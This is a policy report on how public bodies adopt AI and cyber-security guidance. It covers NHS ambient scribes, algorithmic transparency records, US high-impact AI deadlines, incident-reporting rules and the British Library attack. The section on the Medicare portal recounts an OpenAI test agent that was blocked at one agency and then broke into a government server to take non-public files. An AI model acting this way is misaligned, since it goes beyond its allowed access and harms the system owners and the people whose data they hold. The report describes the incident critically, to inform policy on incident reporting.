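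The letter also made clear who would be liable for mistakes. SSLMCs, which represents local GPs, told practices that it would be the organisation or individual clinician using a non-compliant scribe. Grimes and Oskrochi (2025) wrote in *The NHS's digital blind spot* that the letter had exposed how many clinicians did not know their legal duties. Both do commercial work in this field, so they have some interest in the problem being large, but NHS England's own account of widespread use is consistent with their claim.

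### What doctors did next

Two months after the warning letter, an online survey of 1,003 British GPs found that 14% were using ambient scribes and another 39% intended to start soon (*Ambient AI in Primary Care*). Nobody had run the same survey before the letter, so the results can't show whether it reduced use, and they don't separate approved scribes from the others. But the share of GPs planning to start suggests that the letter had not put the profession off.

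A larger survey in 2025 asked 2,108 GPs where their AI tools came from. It covered every kind of AI tool, including chatbots. Healthcare Management's *Over quarter of GPs use AI* reported these results:

| Source of the GP's AI tools | Share of all GPs |
|---|---|
| Provided by the practice | 13% |
| Obtained by the GP | 11% |
| Both | 4% |
| No AI tools | 72% |

Fifteen per cent of GPs used at least one AI tool they had found themselves, more than half of the 28% who used any. This is the best available figure for unapproved AI use in the health service, but it probably overstates the problem. Some GPs own their practices and can approve their own tools. Also, a GP who asks a chatbot to explain a rare disease, without entering a patient's details, takes a much smaller risk than one who records a consultation.

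The GPs who chose their own AI tools were about as worried about them as GPs using tools their practice had chosen. Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* reports that 70% of the first group worried about clinical errors, against 69% of the second, and that 69% of each group worried about privacy. Most of the GPs who chose their own tools would therefore already agree with another letter about the dangers.

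There is less evidence about hospital doctors. In a Royal College of Physicians survey in June 2025, 37% of 571 respondents used AI in clinical practice at least monthly (RCP's *Snapshot of UK physicians*). That includes software that reads scans, which hospitals buy and install centrally, so the figure is weak evidence of how many doctors use AI on their own initiative.

### What hospitals' own records show

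The strongest evidence on hospitals covers digital tools in general, including AI. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England in early 2025 for their paper *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*. They asked how many digital tools each organisation used and how many of those tools had the documents required by the two safety standards.

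Of the 204 organisations that replied, 147 gave enough detail to calculate compliance. In the median organisation, 25.6% of tools had both safety documents. Across all the tools with reported data, 17.3% had both and about 70% had neither. Thirteen organisations said all their tools were fully documented, and 16 said none were.

The median organisation had documented a larger share of its tools than the organisations had as a group, which suggests that those with many tools had documented a smaller share. A hospital with 300 tools needs 300 risk assessments, and only a trained clinical safety officer may carry them out.

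When the document is missing, the hospital has no record that anybody checked how the tool could harm a patient. The tool may still be safe, and many of these tools had probably worked without trouble for years. The true position could be worse than the replies suggest. Three trusts reported using only three digital tools each, which is hard to believe of a modern hospital. An organisation can't assess tools it doesn't know it has, and an AI scribe on a doctor's own phone would probably not appear in its answer.

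Both standards are legal requirements, but Oskrochi and colleagues found no central system for monitoring compliance with them. NHS England can see within days which trusts have not acknowledged a cyber alert, whereas academics had to write to each trust to find out how many had assessed their digital tools. Some trusts replied that they did not hold the information.

### A register, and then a change in the rules

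In January 2026 NHS England opened a register of AI scribe suppliers to help hospitals choose. It listed 19 suppliers by March, according to HTN's *Ambient scribe technology guidance for healthcare and information governance professionals launches* (2026). Suppliers certify themselves and upload their evidence. NHS England checks only that the submission is complete, and states that it does not endorse any of them.

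This saves each hospital from asking suppliers for the same papers, but a busy manager could easily mistake a place on an NHS England list for approval. The hospital still has to read the evidence and carry out its own risk assessment, which most of the tools in the 2025 study lacked.

The rules also changed. In June 2025 NHS England held that any scribe that summarised a consultation had to be registered as at least a Class 1 medical device, the lowest-risk category. On 29 July 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, published guidance. The two bodies told trusts in a joint letter, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), that some products that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices. Products meant to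 support diagnosis or treatment still are.

A scribe that a careful hospital rejected in 2025 because it was not registered might therefore have been acceptable a year later without any change to the software. Doctors who ignored the letter may feel vindicated on that point and take the next warning less seriously. Some of the "non-compliant" use in 2025 also broke a requirement that the regulator later decided was unnecessary. How much is unknown, because the letter's other complaints, about data protection and clinical safety, still stand.

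The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* described notes in which the software had recorded a spoken sentence slightly wrong, which is enough to do harm if the sentence names a drug. Clinicians are supposed to catch such errors when they review the notes, but a tired doctor checking the thirtieth plausible summary of the day may miss them.

Patients could also catch some errors if they knew about the software. For *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), Healthwatch collected 44 personal accounts and commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults. People preferred doctors to ask before using a scribe, and some felt that a doctor who had used one without telling them had broken their trust.

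In August 2026, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England, began an inquiry into hospitals' use of AI scribes. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* gives as one reason that routes for reporting AI-related incidents may not be developed enough to reveal new dangers. The report is due in summer 2027, when the first NHS guidance on scribes will be more than two years old.

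### British departments publish records

In November 2021 the UK government introduced the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template in which a public body describes an algorithmic tool, why it uses the tool and how the tool affects decisions. The standard applies to tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about them, so it excludes a tool that only tidies up officials' emails.

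Publishing these records became mandatory for departments and their arm's-length bodies, which are the agencies and other organisations that departments sponsor. Few complied at first. The Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025, although the National Audit Office had reported in *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) that 37% of the 87 bodies it surveyed were already using AI. By April 2026 there were 125 records, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

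The government promised that by the end of 2025 departments would publish a record for every relevant tool they had identified by March that year, and the article reports that they did. As with CISA's patching deadlines, a specific task with a fixed date seems to have worked better than the general requirement.

But the promise left out arm's-length bodies, which are also supposed to publish records. It covered only tools that departments had "identified" by March 2025, when many departments were just starting to use generative AI. A department that searched badly therefore had fewer records to write.

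It is hard to say whether 125 is a large or small share of the total. American agencies list more than 3,600 uses of AI, but they include research projects, trials and back-office tools, and their government is much larger. The American category closest to the British one, "high-impact" AI, has 445 entries. An outsider who suspects that a British department has left out a tool has no complete list to check its records against. Hospitals and councils can also publish records, but do not have to.

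Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025, but researchers led by a team at the University of Sydney found that many of these statements were hard to find or uninformative (ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026)).

### The American deadline of 3 April 2026

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gave federal agencies a year, until April 2026, to safeguard their high-impact AI or stop using it. OMB defines this as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, train its users and give people a way to appeal.

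An agency can avoid these requirements in three ways. Its chief AI officer can waive a requirement after a written risk assessment, exempt a small, short trial by certifying it, or accept that the system is not high-impact after all.

An earlier version of these rules, under President Biden, had a deadline of December 2024. Of 227 systems that agencies had first identified as affecting rights or safety, 206 (91%) got extensions of up to a year, according to MeriTalk's *Feds double AI use cases in 2024 to 1700*.

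Waivers were rare in 2026. Reporters for FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies what they had done, and found the Energy Department to be one of the only ones with a waiver in use. The agencies took a variety of other courses:

| Agency | What it had done by mid-April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported that its one high-impact tool complied and that it had paused or ended any that did not |
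| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguards for 90 tools in use, and withdrew or retired four others |
| Energy | Relabelled two tools in use, including versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled one tool, and had not finished the work on another |
| NASA | Reported that its one tool had proper guardrails, while its own inventory listed an unfinished independent review |
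| Homeland Security, Justice, Health, Commerce, Transportation | Published no update |

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use lacked some of the required information about safeguards. The figure needs careful reading because agencies had begun publishing the inventories behind it in January, before the deadline, and several added details in April. A blank box may also mean that an official did not fill in the form, rather than that nobody tested the system, and the public could not tell which.

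Changes to systems' risk labels are harder to interpret. Brookings matched entries across two years and found that 32 systems had lost their high-risk label, including nine that the Justice Department used for law enforcement. Another eight systems had gained the label. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies had decided 110 systems were not high-impact, even though OMB presumes that systems in those categories are.

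Some of those decisions are surely right, since an assistant that drafts emails is not the basis for deciding anyone's benefits claim. But "a principal basis" is a loose test, because most systems inform an official who then decides. The agency applying the test would also have to do the extra work if a system met it. OMB requires agencies to publish a justification for each such decision, as far as the law allows, and it can ask to see the paperwork.

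Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July, three months late. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity-checking tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the safeguard entries it had completed. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence-plate reader, which had been in operation since September 2025, back to "pilot". Pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards if they are small and short-lived. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) also found signs that the rule was working. The Transportation Security Administration had classed a screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards, and immigration officials had retired a system that scored how likely people were to abscond.

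The deadline therefore got agencies to act, as CISA's deadlines do. But an agency can change whether an AI system counts as high-impact by editing a spreadsheet, whereas a scanner can detect whether a server has a patch.

### Councils and the sixteen documents

Councils have no equivalent deadline. *Buying AI* (2024), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, analysed 16 pieces of legislation, guidance and policy that a council has to read before it buys AI. None of them fully explained how to buy AI in the public interest, and important terms such as fairness had no clear, shared definition.

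The 16 documents came from several parts of government, and no single organisation was responsible for making them fit together. Officials have since added the AI Playbook and the AI security code. Suppose, for illustration, that one council officer needs a week to read all this guidance and decide what it means for a purchase. If 300 councils each did this, they would spend 300 weeks, or more than six years of staff time, on the same reading. Most will sensibly not do it. One competent team could write a single set of model contract clauses, which would save most of that effort and reach the supplier directly.

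The Local Government Association's surveys since 2024 have found that most of the councils that reply are using or exploring AI, and that they commonly name money and staff skills as obstacles. Councils that are more interested in AI may be more likely to reply. The researchers' analysis shows that the guidance was hard to follow, and the surveys show that councils went ahead with AI anyway, but neither measures how many councils followed the guidance. Nobody has done a study of councils like the freedom of information study of hospitals, although the same law would let researchers send councils similar questions.

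### The same causes as for cyber advice

Shortages of skilled staff slow this work, as they do patching. Brookings counted only 160 federal job listings since the start of 2025 for full-time posts that explicitly required AI expertise. Agencies can also lose track of the work when staff leave. US agencies have had to list their uses of AI since 2020, but the Small Business Administration did not publish its first list until March 2026. Its officials could not explain the delay to Congress's audit office, citing missing documentation and staff turnover (GAO, 2026).

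Responsibility for AI scribes is also unclear. The supplier, the hospital and the doctor can each believe that one of the others has checked the software, whereas the usual difficulty with a patch is that several people must agree before anybody acts. The law gives both the supplier and the hospital a task, and NHS England makes the doctor responsible for the final note. HSSIB is investigating, among other things, how well hospital staff understand this division.

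Checking is weak in all of these cases. NHS England checks that suppliers' submissions are complete, British departments identify their own tools, and American agencies classify their own systems. Much of the American evidence comes from reporters and researchers who compared old and new versions of the inventories. They could do this only because agencies have to publish the inventories.

### Causes that are new

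Ignoring a cyber alert is a failure to act, but a doctor who uses an unapproved AI scribe has chosen to do so, usually because it helps with the job. Anyone with a phone can start using a scribe between patients without the organisation knowing, which is not true of network equipment such as a NetScaler gateway. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells staff to check first that their organisation has approved a product. That depends on staff reading the guidance and on the organisation being able to tell them whether the product is approved.

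A hospital that takes six months to approve a software patch leaves its servers exposed for that time. A similar delay in approving an AI scribe will probably lead some of its doctors to find their own. GPs in the Nuffield Trust's focus groups said they mostly used the time AI saved them to rest and cut overtime, so a ban would take away something they value. A stricter approval process could therefore lead to less safe use unless it is also quick.

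Suppliers can also add AI to a product that a public body has already bought. The buyer may have assessed the original product properly and never been asked about the addition. Some American agencies now keep a separate list of commercial AI, which includes features built into Adobe's programs and the iPhone. More than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025, an official from the Office of Management and Budget told a conference.

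NHS England warns that products built on language models may gain functions unintentionally, and that users can push them beyond their intended purpose through typed instructions. A doctor who asks an AI note-taking scribe to suggest a diagnosis is using it for something its supplier never submitted for approval. If the supplier adds that function in an update, the scribe may become a medical device, and every hospital using it has to notice the change.

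In their July letter, NHS England and the MHRA asked boards to have a process for reviewing changes to AI tools, and contracts that let them audit the supplier and manage updates to the AI model. Making suppliers announce each change to every customer would be more reliable, because they know about it first. Suppliers could also help detect unapproved use, since they know who has opened an account. A hospital could ask each supplier on NHS England's register how many people had signed up with the hospital's email addresses, and compare that with its list of approved users. This would miss doctors who use a private address and suppliers that never joined the register.

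## How do agencies learn what went wrong?

HSSIB opened its inquiry into AI scribes partly because hospitals' reports might not reveal new dangers. Cyber security agencies have the same difficulty. CISA needs evidence before it can add a flaw to its catalogue, and that evidence is often in the logs of an organisation that attackers have broken into. If the organisation doesn't report the attack, other owners of the same equipment keep treating the flaw as not urgent.

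Reports also show agencies where their own advice failed. CISA and the NCSC told firewall owners how to find Firestarter only after CISA found it at an agency that had followed the earlier order.

Agencies can also learn from near misses. In May 2021 Ireland's Department of Health stopped the attackers who shut down the health service. If organisations had to report only serious disruption, the health service would have to report its attack but the department would not, even though the department's report would show which defences worked.

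### Who must report, and how fast

| Who must report | What they must report | To whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any UK organisation holding personal data | A data breach likely to put people at risk | ICO | 72 hours |
| NHS trusts, under the NIS Regulations | An incident with a significant effect on an essential service | Department of Health and Social Care | 72 hours |
| US federal agencies | A confirmed security incident | CISA | 1 hour |
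| US critical infrastructure, under a rule not yet in force | A substantial incident, or a ransom payment | CISA | 72 hours, or 24 for a payment |
| Australian critical infrastructure | An incident with a significant effect, or a lesser one | Australian Signals Directorate | 12 hours, or 72 for a lesser one |

English trusts meet both of their reporting duties through a tool in the Data Security and Protection Toolkit, so one form can reach the department and the ICO. This is simpler than in 2017, when hospitals hit by WannaCry decided for themselves which body to call.

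Councils are outside the NIS rules, so their main legal duty to report an attack is to the ICO. Ransomware nearly always triggers this duty, because locking residents' records counts as a breach even if nobody steals them. As a data protection regulator, the ICO needs to know whose data the attackers reached, while the NCSC would want to know which flaw they used and whether the council had seen the alert about it. Councils can also tell the NCSC and the local government ministry, but they don't have to.

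The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced, would require regulated organisations to send the regulator and the NCSC, at the same time, a short notice of an incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours. It would also extend the reporting duty to incidents likely to have a significant effect, which should bring in some near misses. Data centres and managed service providers would have to tell any customers an attack is likely to affect. A hospital's IT supplier would then have a legal duty to tell it about such attacks, in addition to any duty in their contract.

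In the United States, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022, but CISA missed the legal deadline for the detailed rule. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) gave a new date, which also slipped. CISA sent the final text to the White House on 1 October, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026), and it was still awaiting review on 10 November, as Mascellino reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). In the meantime, CISA has added questions about attackers' methods to its existing incident reporting form.

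The rule's scope is still undecided. CISA's 2024 draft covered hospitals with at least 100 beds, small rural "critical access" hospitals, and local governments serving 50,000 people or more. If those thresholds stay, the rule will exclude many county governments. Covered hospitals will have a second reporting deadline, since health privacy law already gives them up to 60 days to report large breaches of patient data. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said officials had given the overlap "a lot of attention" (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026)).

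### No single count

Britain's incident reports go to several places, and nobody has combined them. In October 2025 the NAO noted that the NCSC provided incident insights and thematic assessments but had published no unified statistical analysis of threats to the public sector. For its guide, the NAO had to use the NCSC's incident figures for the year to August 2021.

A hospital board therefore can't look up how often trusts like its own are attacked, or through what kind of weakness. The NCSC also can't easily tell whether the bodies that acted on its alerts suffered less harm than those that didn't.

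Australia publishes more numbers, but they measure how many warnings its agency sent, not how many recipients acted on them. The Australian Signals Directorate issued more than 4,400 warnings in its latest reporting year, 80% more than the year before, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). The count could have risen because attacks rose or because the agency got better at spotting exposed machines.

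### What the British Library admitted

In March 2024, less than five months after a ransomware gang attacked it, the British Library published an 18-page review called *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack*. Most public bodies that suffer an attack publish only a short statement and an apology.

The Library's most useful admission in the review concerns a server it had installed in February 2020 so that outside partners and IT administrators could log in remotely. The attackers probably got in through this server, though the Library couldn't be certain because they had destroyed much of the evidence. The Library had introduced multi-factor authentication for its cloud services in 2020, but not for this server, because of practicality, cost and the effect on other projects. Staff flagged the risk at the time but, according to the review, people had perhaps not fully appreciated it.

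The review also describes a missed chance. Security software raised an alarm two days before the attack. Staff investigated, found nothing obviously malicious, changed the password on the account concerned and let it back on to the network. Many technicians would have done the same, so others can learn from the case.

The Library also disclosed that it had lost its Cyber Essentials Plus certificate in 2022, when the scheme raised its standard and some of the Library's older systems no longer met it. It had safe copies of its digital collections but nowhere to restore them, partly because the attackers had destroyed servers. Few organisations that test their backups check whether they would still have working servers to restore them to after an attack.

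The review ends with 16 lessons for other institutions. They include putting multi-factor authentication on everything that faces the internet, dividing up networks and monitoring them more closely, keeping outside experts on call, and rehearsing for the loss of every system at once. The review also recommends more cyber expertise at senior level and planning for the welfare of staff, who in the Library's case faced months of disruption and the theft of their personal data.

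Hardly any of this was new. The NCSC had been recommending multi-factor authentication for years. The review is useful to an agency because it explains why a well-run institution did not act on a risk it knew about, which a technical report on the gang's methods would not have explained.

Others have certainly read the British Library's review of its cyber attack. The NAO used the Library as a case study in its 2025 audit of government's cyber resilience, and its guide for audit committees tells them to ask whether their organisation reassesses its plans against breaches that others have reported. The ICO decided in 2025 not to investigate the Library further and commended it for publishing the review. It is much harder to establish whether any hospital or council turned on multi-factor authentication because of the review, and no survey seems to have covered it. The same kind of evidence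 is missing for PwC's report on the attack on Ireland's health service.

### An AI agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into an Australian government website. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack* (2026) called it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Readers can follow the warning almost hour by hour in emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November, after a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out.

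OpenAI was testing an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health insurance scheme. Without an account or password, it found a way to make the server carry out instructions typed into the public reporting page, and retrieved public and non-public files. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dates the breach to 18 June, which was the date in California at the time.

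Nobody at Services Australia noticed the Medicare breach, and nobody at OpenAI did until the company reviewed billions of old training and test runs after a July incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August.

OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, using an address the agency keeps for members of the public who spot security problems. OpenAI described the flaw, said it had found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records or personal information, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the email at 2.12 p.m. on Friday 11 September. They began testing the claim on the Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday 15 September, when they also told the Australian Signals Directorate. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator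 and the Australian AI Safety Institute did not find out until nine days after the email.

Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details of the breach on 22 September, 12 days after the company had offered them, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month and said Altman did not mention the breach. By 24 September the government had made it public.

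About 92 days passed between the break-in and the prime minister's office hearing of it:

- 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident
- 29 days between that record and the email
- 9 days inside the Australian government

Most of the criticism was about the 29 days. OpenAI accepted it in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), where it apologised and conceded that it should have handled its response better. It had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, but now thinks it should have shared preliminary findings. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then apologised in person to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney.

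The nine-day delay matters more to other public bodies because it is the one they could shorten. Services Australia's security operations centre worked round the clock, but the inbox for outside warnings was checked only once a day. The email also reported a "security vulnerability", so staff treated it as a tip about a possible flaw that they had to verify first. A message headed "our system broke into yours on this date" might have moved faster. It also didn't help that the first people to learn of the report were technicians whose job was to check it, and they seem to have finished checking before passing it upwards.

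Albanese called the incident serious but its effect on personal privacy "minor", and the government ordered departments to review the security of their outdated systems (CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026)).

### What Australia has proposed

On the day the breach became public, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet began a rapid review. The review's *Terms of Reference* covered what reporting duties, thresholds and pathways AI incidents need, and how officials should pass news of them upwards. The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November but did not publish the review's findings.

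Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) describes the main recommendations to the Australian government. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including of misaligned behaviour, where an AI system acts against its developer's intentions. Others are to explore protections for developers and others who disclose incidents and near misses, and to look at new criminal penalties, including an offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by its model.

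Albanese went further than the recommendations by promising an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties, and a law in 2027 that would require AI companies to notify the government rapidly of incidents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations set neither a reporting rule nor a start date. Companies have no new duty until parliament passes the law, although headlines say that Australia "will mandate" reporting.

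How much such a law would achieve depends partly on when the reporting deadline starts to run. If the law had given OpenAI 72 hours from discovery, the company would have had to report by 15 August, 26 days before it did. But that deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before anybody at OpenAI knew. Only a duty to monitor agents while they run would shorten that delay.

The threshold for reporting also matters. Suppose a company runs two billion tests a year and, in one of every ten million, an AI agent does something it shouldn't on somebody else's system (these figures are invented). The company would file 200 reports a year, which a regulator could read. If the law also covered every odd action inside the company's own test environment, there might be hundreds of thousands of reports, and the regulator would have to find the Medicare report among them.

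### Whom to tell about an AI incident

| Country | A public body that an AI agent has attacked | An AI company whose model has broken into a public body |
|---|---|---|
| UK | The usual cyber routes: NCSC, ICO, and the health department or the Government Cyber Coordination Centre | No duty specific to AI. The NCSC and the affected body are the obvious choices |
| US | CISA, compulsory for federal agencies and voluntary for most others | No general federal duty. California requires reports of the gravest incidents |
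| Australia | Australian Signals Directorate | No duty specific to AI until the planned law |

The left-hand column is fairly well settled, because a break-in is treated the same way whether a person or an AI did it. A public body has more trouble reporting a failure of its own AI tool. If an AI scribe puts the wrong drug in a patient's notes, the hospital can use NHS England's patient safety reporting service. It can also tell the MHRA if the scribe counts as a medical device, but since July some do not. If a council's chatbot gives one tenant's details to another, the council needs to tell the ICO about the data, but no agency has the job of warning other councils that use the same chatbot.

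Britain has no settled route for AI companies to report incidents. The AI Security Institute knows most about the models and works with their developers, but it can't require them to report. The NCSC takes reports of flaws in government websites when the finder can't reach the owner, and that service would probably have got OpenAI's email to the right people faster than a public inbox. But it is meant for flaws, and a company that discovers an intrusion by its own software has more to explain. The Bill's four new groups do not include AI developers.

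California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law defines these incidents mostly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. The Medicare breach hurt nobody, so it would probably not have counted, and the law would not have required anyone to tell Australia.

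### Reasons for keeping quiet

Organisations that say little after an attack usually have a reason. Investigators may not want the attackers to know what they have found. Lawyers worry that an admission will help people sue over their stolen data. Managers fear for their jobs, and technicians fear being blamed for a spending decision that somebody else made years earlier.

An investigation can justify withholding details for a few days or weeks, because police may need to keep a server's address secret and early accounts are often wrong. It is a weak reason to say nothing at all. During OpenAI's 29-day delay, a short private notice would have let Services Australia close the hole while the company finished its work. The Bill's two stages likewise separate the notice from the full account. The Library's review suggests that even the public account need not be delayed for very long.

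The legal risk to British public bodies is real but smaller than many managers probably think. Since 2022 the ICO has mostly reprimanded them rather than fined them. The British Library was not penalised for its frankness, but one case is thin evidence, and the Library had no competitors and a good deal of public sympathy. Hackney's dispute with the ICO shows why a council might be more guarded, since anything it published about its patching would have become evidence.

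Governments can make reporting less risky by limiting what officials may do with a report. Australia already restricts how its cyber agencies may use what victims tell them, and mostly keeps that information from regulators. The rapid review suggested something similar for AI developers. In the United States, associations of infrastructure companies have asked Congress to renew for another ten years the 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about threats, according to Geller's *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (2026). Such protection may make it harder for people harmed by an attack to learn whose fault it was. Protecting only the report itself, while leaving regulators free to find the same facts for themselves, seems a fair compromise.

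Blame is hard to remove through legislation, but the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) offers one model. It investigates harm to patients without assigning fault, and the law protects what staff tell it. No British body does this for cyber attacks across the public sector. The United States had a broadly similar body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which published detailed accounts of major attacks. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at phone companies.

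Publishing a review takes staff time and embarrasses the organisation that writes it, while the benefit goes almost entirely to others, so few bodies will follow the Library's example unless somebody asks them to. When departments give a hospital or council emergency money after an attack, they could normally require it to publish a review with dangerous details removed. In November, by contrast, Australia published its recommendations without the findings. The most useful facts for anyone who runs a security inbox came out two weeks later, because a senator had asked for the emails.
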